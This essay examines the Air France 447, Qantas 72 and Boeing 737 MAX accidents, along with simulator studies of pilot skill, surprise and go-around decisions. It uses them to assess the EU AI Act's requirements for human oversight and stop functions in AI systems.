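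The aircraft's flight director, a pair of crossbars on the main display that show a pilot where to point the nose, also gave the wrong guidance. The bars had vanished with the valid speed data. They reappeared automatically once two sources agreed, four seconds before the continuous stall warning, and called for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. BEA thinks the flying copilot probably followed them, perhaps believing they would help hold the cruising level. The procedure for unreliable airspeed tells crews to switch the flight director off, but this crew never connected the lost speeds with that procedure.

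BEA also suggests that the flying copilot feared that the aircraft was flying too fast. A stalling wing shakes the aircraft, and pilots wrongly associate this shaking with excessive speed. Nearly a minute after the continuous stall warning began, the copilot said "I have the impression we have speed" and cut the thrust to idle. A pilot who believed that an A330 cannot stall, which is true only under normal law, would have had another reason to dismiss the warning.

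These explanations are reconstructions, and some compete. The flight director explanation has the best support, because the nose stayed close to the bar, on average slightly above it. The explanation that the crew believed the aircraft could not stall has the least support, because none of them voiced that belief.

The warning then misled the crew in a different way. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the stall warning stops working. The designers wanted to prevent false alarms when too little air flows past the sensors. But this aircraft was in a full stall, falling so steeply with its nose up that its measured speed dropped below 60 knots, and the warning stopped after 54 seconds. When the copilot who was flying correctly lowered the nose, the speed readings became valid and the warning came back. A pilot who judged each input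 by whether it stopped the alarm would have concluded that pulling back helped.

This reversal cannot explain why the aircraft stalled, because the warning had by then sounded correctly for almost a minute. But it may have removed the crew's remaining chance to recover. The captain returned at about the time the warning stopped. He had seen none of the preceding events, and the copilots told him they had lost control and "tried everything". BEA is certain that the warning's stops and starts added to his confusion. Recovery was unlikely even without them. By 31,500 feet, about two minutes after the disconnection, the angle of attack was around 40 degrees, and BEA held that only an extremely determined crew who understood the situation well might have recovered.

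### What the Air France crew had practised

All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the 2008–2009 training season. Both copilots had also studied the effects of shaking in alternate law when they qualified on the smaller Airbus A320, and in 2004 the flying copilot had practised recognising an approaching stall. Their later A330 courses covered only the differences from aircraft they already flew. The records BEA lists for the copilots mention no exercise in flying by hand at high altitude, while the captain's include a 1997 exercise on flight at 35,000 feet.

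Air France's manual covered the physics of high-altitude flight in 38 pages, with real cases. BEA took the climb as a likely sign that the copilots had not absorbed this theory. BEA also explained that the stall warning depends on a pilot recognising the signal, believing it and recalling the right response within seconds, although most pilots meet an approaching stall only a few times in a career. The safeguard therefore relied on the kind of unused knowledge that Bainbridge expected to fade.

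### Qantas 72: two dives

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth in clear weather. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the upset that followed to unit 1, one of the aircraft's three air data inertial reference units. The unit began sending intermittent false values, or "spikes", to other systems, and marked false speeds and angles of attack as valid. The autopilot disconnected two seconds after the spikes began, and the captain took control.

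Within five seconds, caution messages started to appear on the screen that lists faults and the steps for handling them. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded in short bursts, although the aircraft was not close to either limit. The captain's speed and altitude readings were fluctuating, but the right-hand display and the standby instruments were steady, so the captain flew by those. The captain was suspicious of what the aircraft was showing and asked for the first officer, who had just left on a rest break.

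Two minutes after the fault began, the nose dropped. The flight-control computers normally use the average of the angles of attack from units 1 and 2. If either deviates sharply from the other readings, they use a stored value for 1.2 seconds instead. This filter worked well against a single spike, but the false reading got through if another spike was present 1.2 seconds after the first began. The computers then calculated that the angle of attack was dangerously high and pushed the nose down, as Boeing's trim system would later do on the 737 MAX. They were enforcing the kind of protection that the Air France aircraft had lost.

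The nose reached 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The controls then worked normally, and the captain stopped the descent after the aircraft had lost 690 feet. The computers had commanded the dive for less than two seconds, but that threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. More than 60 passengers had been sitting with their belts unfastened. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. A second, milder dive came 2 minutes 41 seconds after the first. The nose reached 3.5 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 400 feet.

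The crew could not rule out a third dive. They declared an emergency and diverted to Learmonth, about 150 kilometres from where the first dive occurred. The captain flew by hand for the rest of the flight, without automatic thrust, and trimmed the aircraft manually because the automatic trim had stopped working. The second officer controlled the cabin pressure by hand. Faults also kept the crew from loading a satellite-guided approach, so the captain descended in wide turns, tested the controls above 10,000 feet and made a visual approach. They landed about 50 minutes after the first dive.

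### What the Qantas crew could switch off

Switching off the air data part of unit 1 would have prevented the first dive. The button was on the overhead panel, but the pilots had no instruction to press it. The fault screen listed the unit's other half, the inertial part, which measures orientation and position. After the first dive, the crew followed the screen's instructions to feed the captain's display from unit 3 and to turn one of the flight-control computers off and on again. The aircraft dived a second time while they were working through the messages. Later, on the advice of Qantas maintenance staff in Sydney, they switched that computer off altogether, but the messages and false warnings continued and the crew could not silence them.

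Switching off the autopilot could not have helped, because the command to dive came from the computers between the sidestick and the elevators. The captain had taken over the flying, but those computers, which were about to fail, still controlled the elevators.

Three crews are known to have met this fault, all on Qantas A330s. The first, in September 2006, was flying the same aircraft as flight 72, with the same unit. They switched off the air data after 30 minutes, once they had noticed an intermittent fault light, and the aircraft did not dive. The crew of flight 72 saw no such light. The fault occurred again on another aircraft in December 2008, after Airbus had issued a procedure and Qantas had added it to pilots' training. That crew switched off the air data in 28 seconds.

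The crew of flight 72 had 121 seconds to prevent the first dive. A crew who already knew the answer could have acted in that time, but the ATSB did not think it reasonable to expect this of a crew who had to work it out. The 28 seconds should not be taken as a typical reaction time, because those pilots had heard about the accident less than three months earlier and knew exactly what to look for. Even then, the procedure stopped the false air data but not the unit's inertial data, so Airbus revised it in January 2009.

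### Why the outcomes differed

Two flights with different faults cannot show which factor decided the outcome. They do make some explanations more plausible than others.

The most obvious difference is the cues each crew had. Both had reason to doubt the stall warnings they heard, but only the Qantas crew could safely discount them. The Qantas captain could check the warnings against two reliable displays, in daylight and clear air. The Air France copilots were in cloud at night, and for the first half-minute both speed displays captured by the recorder were wrong. The monitoring copilot also switched the right-hand display to another source just before its original source recovered, which kept the false speed there for longer. By the time all the displays agreed, about a minute in, the pilots were no longer in a state to use them.

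How long the upset lasted matters at least as much. The Qantas crew had the more puzzling fault, but the flying was easier once the aircraft dived, because the dives ended when the computers stopped commanding them. The captain pulled back on the stick before the computers could respond to it, so his skill affected how smoothly the aircraft recovered, not whether the dive stopped. ATSB noted that a startled pilot could easily have pulled too hard and caused more injuries, but it also thought it very unlikely that the design fault could have led to anything worse than what happened. The Air France stall got deeper for as long as the nose stayed up, and each second of delay called for a more forceful correction.

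Both pilots also pulled back on the stick. That is the natural response to a dropping nose, and it was correct on flight 72. But flight 447 stalled, and recovering from a stall requires pushing the nose down while the aircraft is already falling.

Experience explains less of the difference between the two flights than it first appears to. The Qantas captain had 13,592 flying hours, including 2,453 on the A330, while the flying copilot on Air France 447 had 2,936, including 807 on the A330. But the monitoring copilot on the Air France flight had 4,479 hours on the type, more than anyone in the Qantas cockpit. Airline pilots spend most of their flying hours watching an autopilot, so experiments on hand-flying and surprise are a better guide to the effect of practice than these totals. It probably mattered more that the Qantas captain was at the controls when the trouble started, whereas the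 Air France captain had left the cockpit without formally naming which copilot was in charge.

The aircraft were also in different states at handover. The Qantas captain took over in smooth air, at a normal speed and under normal law. The captain made small nose-up inputs too, and the aircraft rose 180 feet. The Air France copilot, flying in turbulence without stall protection, climbed about 3,000 feet.

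### Crew, design and training

The BEA does not assign blame, but five of the six causes in its summary are things the crew did or failed to do. The sixth is the loss of consistent speed readings. The BEA's 41 safety recommendations are broader, covering training, simulators, cockpit design, certification and the oversight of airlines.

French courts have disagreed about whether Airbus and Air France were guilty of manslaughter. A lower court cleared both companies in 2023, finding some errors of "imprudence" but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026 the Paris appeals court reversed this and held them "solely and entirely responsible", as AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reported. The court fined each company €225,000, the maximum. It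 considered that they should have dealt sooner with the known risks of probe icing and poor pilot training (Airways' *air france airbus found guilty in af447 crash* quotes its phrase "foretold catastrophe"). Both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court. Analysts did not expect the ruling to change regulators' views of the accident, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

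BEA's evidence supports much of the case against the companies. The stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, the flight director indicated nose-up, and the listed training did not include the task the copilots suddenly faced. But "solely" is hard to accept as a description of causes, because the aircraft would not have stalled when it did if a pilot had not pulled the nose up. The word makes more sense as a judgement about duty, because the manufacturer and the airline could have prepared the copilots well in advance for a hazard that the copilots had only seconds to deal with.

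Nobody has had a comparable argument over the Qantas crew, whom the ATSB praised for sound judgement. It criticised the design instead. When Airbus developed the software in the early 1990s, its safety assessment did not fully consider frequent spikes from a data unit, and the unit's self-tests could not catch this kind of false air data. The system still met its certification requirements, since this was the only such dive in over 28 million flight hours. The ATSB also saw good reasons why nobody had investigated the 2006 incident further, as it had looked like a case of nuisance messages. A regulator could therefore find that the system complied and the crew made no serious mistake, even though the accident seriously injured 12 people.

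### Detecting an anomaly and interpreting it

In the AI Act's terms, Airbus corresponds to the provider, the airline to the deployer and the pilots to the overseers.

Article 14(4)(a) covers two tasks, detecting malfunctions and dealing with them, and both crews found detection easier. The Air France copilots called out the loss of airspeed readings in 11 seconds, and the Qantas crew knew within moments that something was wrong. Neither crew could identify the cause and the right response in time. Both would have passed an oversight test that checked only whether people noticed the fault.

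Interpreting the output, which clause (c) covers, was harder. On Air France 447, the stall warning could be silent either because the wing was not stalled or because the computers had no valid reading, and no stall-specific indication showed the pilots which. Training can help people handle this ambiguity, but the provider is better placed to remove it. The same problem could arise at a waterworks if an alarm for excess disinfectant went silent whenever the sensor reading left its valid range. An overseer would then take the silence to mean the dose was safe when it was at its highest.

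On Qantas 72, nobody could have given the crew the information they needed, because neither Airbus nor the maker of the data unit had identified the fault. Instructions for use can cover only failures that the provider knows about. Airbus protected the December crew by quickly sharing what it had learned, issuing a procedure to operators eight days after the accident. The AI Act allows a provider about twice as long just to report most serious incidents.

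That speed may be harder to match with AI. The ATSB never found out what triggered the faulty unit, but simulations confirmed that the spikes could produce the dives, and analysis of the software showed the 1.2-second gap. Airbus could then tell pilots which button to press and later rewrite the rule. A system trained on data can also present a wrong value as valid, but it may contain no single rule for an investigator to find.

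The Air France copilot who probably followed the flight director into the stall may have shown automation bias, the subject of clause (b). The Qantas crew, by contrast, left the second autopilot off for the rest of the flight. The ATSB thought this understandable, and it let the captain react faster to another dive. But the fault had not affected that autopilot, and using it would have reduced the captain's workload. Both crews lacked a way to tell the sound parts of the system from the faulty ones, and a general caution about relying on automation would not have given them one.

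## Pilots' hand-flying skill and required stops in routine flying

Accident reports cover only flights that went wrong, so the two A330 flights cannot show how well a typical crew copes without automation, or how often crews correct a problem before it does harm. Researchers have studied the first question in simulators, and observers on normal airline flights have gathered evidence on the second. Airline pilots are a favourable test of human fallback because they hold licences, fly often and return regularly to a simulator for training and checks. The AI Act doesn't guarantee that an overseer will have a licence, frequent practice, or regular training and checks.

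### Which skills last

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, had them stop flying for four months and then tested them. Their "hand-eye" skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, held up surprisingly well. Their cognitive skills, such as remembering the steps of a procedure and picturing where the aircraft was, deteriorated significantly. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) say in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* that American rules on recent practice fit this pattern. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by visual rules, but may not fly on instruments after six months of inactivity. Airline pilots are rarely inactive, so such a limit does not protect the skills they leave to the automation.

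Casner and colleagues tested those skills in 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours each. In a NASA simulator, the pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a flight director, then by hand without one. The copilot, who was working with the researchers, carried out the pilot's instructions but did not point out problems.

Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all these aids off. Even so, the pilots left the assigned course once in 48 attempts when they flew the arrival without the aids. They missed five of 48 assigned altitudes, compared with one of 48 on autopilot, but results on the arrival did not differ significantly between conditions. They had more trouble in the missed approach, the busy climb after an abandoned landing, where they strayed from 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

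The researchers then took away the flight management computer, which keeps track of the route and shows it on a map. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, a skill they had all learned in basic training but no longer practised. They could still work the equipment: 15 tuned the radio correctly, and 15 reached the beacon. But they lost track of where they were and what came next, and only one completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Four missed a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart, and three went below the minimum altitude for the approach.

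Finally, the researchers secretly disabled the system that announces instrument failures and introduced three faults. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| Fault | Remarked that something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Followed the false reading too far | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lags | 16 | 11 | 12 (left the assigned altitude) | 13 |
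| Heading indicator is skewed | 15 | 10 | 6 (left the assigned heading) | 9 |
| All airspeed readings are false | 16 | 15 | 15 (set off the stall warning) | 15 |

Like the A330 crews, these pilots were much better at noticing a fault than at dealing with it. At the first stall warning, 14 of the 16 correctly lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half set off the warning no more than twice, while the others set it off between four and 13 times. Those who said their airline training covered puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

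About every two minutes, an experimenter also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds were elsewhere 20% of the time with the flight management computer and 5% of the time without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in errors. The researchers infer that pilots may keep their cognitive skills by actively following what the automation does. But a correlation among 16 people can't establish this, since weaker navigators may be more prone to mind wandering. Like Bainbridge, the researchers also doubt that people can keep their attention on a system that seldom fails.

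The study is also limited because nobody had tested these pilots years earlier, so the researchers inferred the loss of skill from what the pilots said about their training. In addition, the copilot stayed silent, whereas a colleague would normally catch some of the errors. Still, the results refine Bainbridge's argument. She expected both manual skill and knowledge to fade, but these pilots had kept more of their manual skill than their knowledge. If the same is true of plant operators, an overseer who stops an AI controller may still know how to work the valves but not what state the process is in or which step comes next.

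### Familiar emergencies without warning

Casner, Geven and Williams had already tested pilots on emergencies they did practise. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* describes their 2013 experiment, which put 18 working 747 pilots through a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies unfolded as they did in training, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). When the same emergencies came in an unfamiliar form, the pilots took longer to respond and often struggled or made critical errors.

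An airline that checked these pilots only on the familiar versions would have passed them all. Regulations encourage such checks by requiring standardised scenarios for pilots' periodic tests, which makes the tests fairly predictable. Casner advised varying the drills and sometimes surprising pilots.

*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) isolated the effect of surprise more carefully. The researchers briefed 20 airline pilots on stall recovery and had them practise it in a moving simulator. Each pilot then met the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without, and half had the surprise first. Before the surprise stall, the researchers told the pilots that a new part of the session, about sensory illusions, had begun. Just as the stall started, they asked for a rating of motion sickness so that the pilot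 looked away from the displays.

The researchers scored four steps of the recovery procedure. The most important is to push the nose down before doing anything forceful with the other controls. Sixteen pilots did this when they expected the stall, but only six did when it surprised them. The number who disconnected the automatic thrust early enough fell from 11 to six, and the number who avoided further stall warnings fell from ten to five. Nine pilots used the trim to help hold the nose down in the expected stall, compared with three in the surprise one. No pilot completed more steps when surprised.

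The pilots had practised the recovery shortly before, so fading skill can't explain the difference. But surprise affected how well they followed the procedure much more than it affected the outcome. Every pilot recovered, and the average height loss rose only from about 1,500 to 1,700 feet. The average response time doubled from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, although some of that delay came from looking away. Landman and colleagues point out that the short practice had not made the pilots fully proficient, since many missed steps even when they knew the stall was coming. More training might therefore make the skill resistant to surprise, but a real emergency would bring more stress than a simulator.

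They define surprise as a mismatch between events and expectations, and startle as a physical reaction to something sudden or threatening. Researchers are now trying to distinguish the two across a wider range of events. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* covers 26 professional pilots in eight simulated scenarios, with a separate questionnaire for each reaction.

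By 2015, European and American regulators had recommended adding surprise to training in recovery from stalls and other upsets. The way pilots practise also seems to matter. Landman (2023) compared pilots who brought on practice stalls themselves with pilots who started each exercise in a fully developed stall. In a later surprise test, the first group pushed the nose down less aggressively but felt more time pressure. Landman concluded that watching a stall develop helps pilots, even if it means departing from the procedure during training. The equivalent for someone overseeing an AI would be to watch a simulated fault develop from its first signs, instead of starting with an alarm and a stop button.

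### What crews correct on normal flights

The main evidence that human fallback works comes from ordinary flights. Two American aviation safety committees set up a joint group of regulators, companies and researchers to study cockpit automation. Its *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) combines accident and incident reports, interviews and the records of observers who sat in on normal flights. Only one in ten observed flights exactly followed the plan the crew had originally entered into the computer.

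Crews had to deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of the observed flights. The working group concluded that pilots manage such malfunctions successfully as part of normal operations. The 20% figure doesn't measure how often they succeeded, but airline accidents are so rare that almost all of these flights must have ended safely. Backup equipment contributed to this, and many of the faults were probably minor.

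Crews have also coped with failures that no checklist fully covered. The working group's examples include the US Airways crew who lost both engines to birds in 2009 and ditched in the Hudson River. Automation also helped, because the aircraft's stall protection stayed active. The case supports keeping a skilled person in the cockpit, but not having that person take over everything.

The figures are less reassuring for "automation errors", which are crews' own mistakes in using the automation, such as a wrong entry in the flight management computer. Crews caught and dealt with 52% of these errors before they led to another error or put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as the wrong altitude. In all, 63% had no such consequence, so at least 11% were harmless even though nobody had caught them in time.

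Crews corrected about half of the errors, even with two trained people in the cockpit checking each other's entries, which is a warning for anyone who plans to rely on one overseer. The rate doesn't measure how well people catch a machine's own wrong outputs, which is a large part of the overseer's job. Crews may also be more careful when an observer is watching.

The working group was less confident about flying by hand. It found manual handling errors in over 60% of the accident reports it reviewed. That figure cannot show how common the errors are on safe flights or whether they are becoming more common. Nearly every group it interviewed mentioned a possible decline in hand-flying skill, but few could offer direct evidence because airlines usually do not collect it. Many trainers thought that recurrent training and checks did too little to maintain or test the skill, since pilots repeat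 familiar hand-flown exercises. Some airlines also tell pilots to prefer the automation because it flies more precisely and reduces their workload. The working group recommended that airlines give pilots opportunities to practise and that training and checks cover manual flying directly.

### The stop that crews seldom use

Pilots can also stop a landing with a go-around, in which they add power, climb away and usually try again. Airlines require one when an approach is "unstable", for instance because the aircraft is too fast, descending too steeply or not yet set up for landing at a specified height. Most policies require a go-around if even one of these measures is outside its limit. Pilots train for go-arounds and have a policy that states when to use them, whereas Article 14 does not state when to use its stop button.

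Crews nearly always land from an unstable approach. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report to the Flight Safety Foundation, states that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that only about 3% of those end in a go-around. Of 10,000 approaches, up to 400 are unstable, and crews break off about 12 of those. The PARC/CAST group's observers also recorded 3%, but both reports draw on work by the same specialist in cockpit observation, so the two figures may not be independent. Airlines that track their own go-around rates for unstable approaches privately reported rates of 3% to 5% to the project, except for a couple that reported nearly 100%.

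To find out why, the project surveyed 2,340 pilots around the world. It randomly assigned those who had both gone around and landed from an unstable approach in the past five years to describe one or the other. The largest differences between pilots describing a go-around and those describing a landing were in how they saw the risk. On a six-point scale of how risky and unmanageable the situation had seemed, the go-around group averaged 4.2 and the landing group 2.4.

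Pilots who went around and pilots who landed both rated their confidence in flying a go-around at about 5.3 out of six. Both groups also expected their company to support a decision to go around, and only 4% to 7% said it reprimanded pilots for doing so. Ability and formal permission therefore do not explain much of the difference between the groups. Pilots who landed reported more pressure from colleagues and less comfort with challenging one another. Across the whole survey, 56% of those who went around remembered somebody prompting the crew to do it, compared with 13% of those who landed.

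Blajev and Curtis also blame the policies and the people who manage them. Pilots do not find the criteria realistic, and fewer than half of those who landed thought their company reprimanded pilots for doing so. A separate survey of 128 airline managers found that they engaged little with the problem and perceived little risk. That sample is weak because fewer than a fifth of the managers who opened the survey completed it, though Blajev and Curtis take the low response as another sign of disengagement.

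The pilots were remembering events from about three years earlier, and they knew how each had ended. Random assignment decided only which event a pilot described, so the weather could still differ between the groups. Pilots who landed reported less wind shear, fewer wet or icy runways and better visibility, so some of them may have judged the risk as low because it was low. But many had second thoughts, and on average those who landed agreed slightly that they should not have landed.

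### Whether crews are right to land

According to the PARC/CAST working group, 87% of unstable approaches ended in a landing within all the usual limits, and another 10% ended in a safe landing that exceeded one, for instance by touching down slightly long. Of the few crews who went around, 98% exceeded a limit in doing so, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. A pilot could reasonably conclude that the required go-around is more likely to exceed a limit than landing is.

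A go-around can also be dangerous. Crews reported to the Foundation's project that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, and pilots are more likely to lose control during a go-around than in other phases of flight. Go-arounds are rare in routine flying, so few pilots practise them regularly outside the simulator. The missed-approach results of Casner and colleagues are consistent with this concern, although their pilots flew without a helpful copilot.

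Blajev and Curtis argue that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents. They base this on two figures. Approach and landing account for about 65% of all accidents, and a go-around could have prevented 83% of the runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, in a 16-year study. The calculation does not work as stated, because it applies the 83% to every approach and landing accident. Excursions make up only 33% of all accidents, so preventing 83% of them would prevent about 27% of all accidents. Elsewhere in their report, they cite an analysis that puts the preventable share of approach and landing accidents in general at over 80%, which would support a figure of about half. Even then, the estimate assumes that the extra go-arounds would be safe.

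The policy on unstable approaches could prevent only some of these accidents, because in just over half of the landing excursions in the 16-year study, the approach was fully stable and the problem arose during the landing.

A high rate of safe landings does not prove that crews are right to continue unstable approaches. A rule against a rare disaster will look unnecessary nearly every time someone breaks it, and each good landing makes the next unstable approach seem more acceptable. The relevant comparison is between the accident risk of continuing and that of going around in the same conditions, which the percentage of normal landings does not measure. Blajev and Curtis accept part of the pilots' case. They say that crews should go around only when continuing is riskier, and that the Foundation's existing criteria may call for go-arounds from approaches with very little risk. They proposed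 new criteria, to be tested before the Foundation adopted them.

### What a competence duty leaves out

An airline crew on an unstable approach generally has the competence, training and authority that Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires of overseers, and a written rule for when to stop. The duty is still useful despite the 3% figure, since a crew without those qualifications would probably do worse. But a water utility could fully meet the duty and still have overseers who hardly ever press the stop button. The go-around is good evidence for Perez's argument that stopping is an institutional practice and more than a technical device.

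The duty also lacks a practice requirement. The American six-month limit is crude, but it accounts for the fact that a qualified person can lose the ability to do the job. The simulator studies suggest that a better rule for AI overseers in a plant would have them regularly run the process without the AI system, focusing on working out the state of the process and choosing the next step. Some of the faults they practise on would be unannounced and unlike those in the manual. The studies used small groups of pilots and conventional automation, so they can't establish the right interval for a waterworks, but they give good reason to doubt that a single training course is enough.

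If people are able to use a stop but don't, practice alone would not solve the problem. Blajev and Curtis recommend criteria that crews find credible, targets for how often crews comply, and a follow-up without punishment after every landing from an unstable approach. They also prioritise automatic alerts, which they think could be the most effective single measure because alerts leave less to the judgement of a pilot intent on landing. A utility could similarly decide in advance which readings require the overseer to stop an AI dosing controller, have the control system alert the overseer to them, and compare how often those readings occurred with how often somebody stopped the controller. If the limits were too strict, overseers would learn to ignore them, as pilots seem to have done. Article 26 does not expressly require a deployer to set such limits or make the comparison.

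## The Boeing 737 MAX and its trim cutout switches

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had two switches that could stop a dangerous automatic function called MCAS, but until October 2018 most of them did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing had still counted on them to recognise and counter MCAS failures within seconds. That month a 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia. Another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, although its crew had used the switches. The two accidents killed all 346 people on board.

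### How MCAS worked

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at an aircraft's tail. Pilots "trim" the aircraft by changing the stabiliser's angle until the nose stays where they want it without constant pressure on the controls. On the 737, they normally do this with switches on the control wheel that run an electric motor, but they can also turn a large wheel beside their seats by hand. The control column moves a different surface, the elevator, so a pilot can hold up the nose of a badly trimmed aircraft by pulling on the column, but has to keep pulling.

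The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this by trimming the nose down. MCAS activated only when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were retracted and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold.

At first MCAS could move the stabiliser at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In March 2016, a year before the aircraft was certified, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. This history comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

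The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS trimmed the nose down for up to about ten seconds. Pilots could interrupt or reverse the movement with their trim switches, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS trimmed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches.

To stop MCAS permanently, pilots had to move two "stabilizer trim cutout" switches between their seats. These disconnected the electric motor from all automatic commands and from the pilots' own trim switches, so pilots could then move the stabiliser only with the hand wheel. In machine-safety terms, the cutout was a stop function for the motor, but it did not return the stabiliser to its position before MCAS moved it.

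The MCAS that Boeing had already built for the KC-46, a US Air Force tanker, had more safeguards. According to the House committee, that version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power to lower the nose. The tanker's pilots could also stop it by pulling back on the stick, which pilots naturally do when the nose drops.

### The assumed response

American certification rules require a manufacturer to rate each possible failure by how much harm it could do, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and did not require a second sensor. The rating assumed that pilots would respond promptly, so Boeing in effect relied on the crew instead of a backup.

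The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both foreign investigations, examined this reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). According to the report, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing also assumed that they would immediately trim away any extra force on the column. If the movement continued, they were expected to treat it as a "runaway stabiliser", a fault they had trained for, and follow a memorised procedure that ended with using the cutout switches and the hand wheel.

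Boeing tested this in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause the movement. In flight, a false angle-of-attack reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree. The test pilots therefore had one clear symptom, while an airline crew would have several that pointed to different faults and checklists.

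The assumed response time is usually given as four seconds. The House committee traces this figure to guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, and cites a circular on approving flight guidance systems such as autopilots. In that guidance, the FAA assumes that pilots will recognise a runaway stabiliser and complete the procedure within four seconds. The NTSB quotes a separate circular on flight tests, which states that pilots will take "immediate action" to relieve heavy control forces. Boeing told the NTSB that it made the same assumptions for the flight controls of all its models.

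An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found no studies that supported the FAA's timing guidance. It noted that pilots in accidents may take much longer than the guidance suggests, and it questioned the three seconds allowed for reacting, presumably after a moment for recognition. Experiments and incidents also cast doubt on the guidance. When Landman and colleagues surprised pilots with a stall, the pilots took about four seconds to begin responding. The Qantas crew already knew what the fault was and still needed 28 seconds to switch off the data unit.

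### What Boeing knew about slower responses

Boeing had its own evidence that four seconds might be too short. In November 2012 an engineer emailed colleagues about simulator tests of a stabiliser runaway during a wind-up turn, a steadily tightening turn used to test an aircraft's handling. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic", because the pilot could no longer stop the aircraft from overspeeding. The engineer asked whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would recognise the fault too slowly, and rate it as catastrophic.

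Boeing instead rated the failure in that manoeuvre as hazardous, on the basis of training and teamwork. It repeated the ten-second finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, the last after the MAX had begun carrying passengers. The House committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA, and Boeing could find no record of sharing the documents. The project's chief engineer, who approved the redesign of MCAS, learned of the finding only while preparing for an interview with the committee's staff in 2020. He also had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

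The ten-second test matters mainly because it shows that professional pilots could differ by six seconds or more in the same simulator, and that the slower one could lose the aircraft. An average response time would have hidden this. The test does not give a deadline for the accident flights. The test pilots were in a tight turn, which is harder to recover from than a normal climb, and in 2012 MCAS was still the weaker version. Both accident crews kept flying for minutes after the first activation.

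In December 2015 another engineer asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. When a test pilot found in June 2016 that MCAS was working against attempts to trim, a colleague asked what would happen with a faulty reading, and another wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. A third engineer did not think the matter affected safety, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". A review meeting that month concluded that no redesign was necessary, and Boeing judged that repeated activations were no worse than one.

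Boeing also removed references to MCAS from the crew manual, with the FAA's approval. Its chief technical pilot for the 737 requested the change on the day Boeing managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, on the grounds that the system operated far outside normal flight. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about the redesign. A draft FAA review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no breach of the rules, so the main weakness lay partly in the rules. They let a manufacturer rely on a human response without showing that crews would respond that way when all the warnings sounded.

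An AI provider could make the same mistake. If it assumes that the overseer will be alert, it could judge a dangerous error tolerable and leave out an automatic safeguard.

### Three flights with a false angle of attack

Three crews faced an MCAS failure on airline flights. The table draws on the NTSB, the House committee and comments by BEA, the French accident investigation agency, which took part in the Ethiopian investigation.

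| | Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error between the sensors | About 20 degrees | About 20 degrees | About 59 degrees |
| Warnings | Stick shaker throughout; speed and altitude disagreements | Stick shaker; speed and altitude disagreements | Stick shaker; speed and altitude disagreements; master caution; later an overspeed warning |
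| MCAS activity | Several inputs | Two inputs, then more than 20 in six minutes | Four activations |
| Cutout switches | Used, reversed, then used again | Not used | Used after the second input, later reversed |
| Trim after the cutout | Crew could trim by hand | No cutout | Nose-down; crew could not move the wheel |
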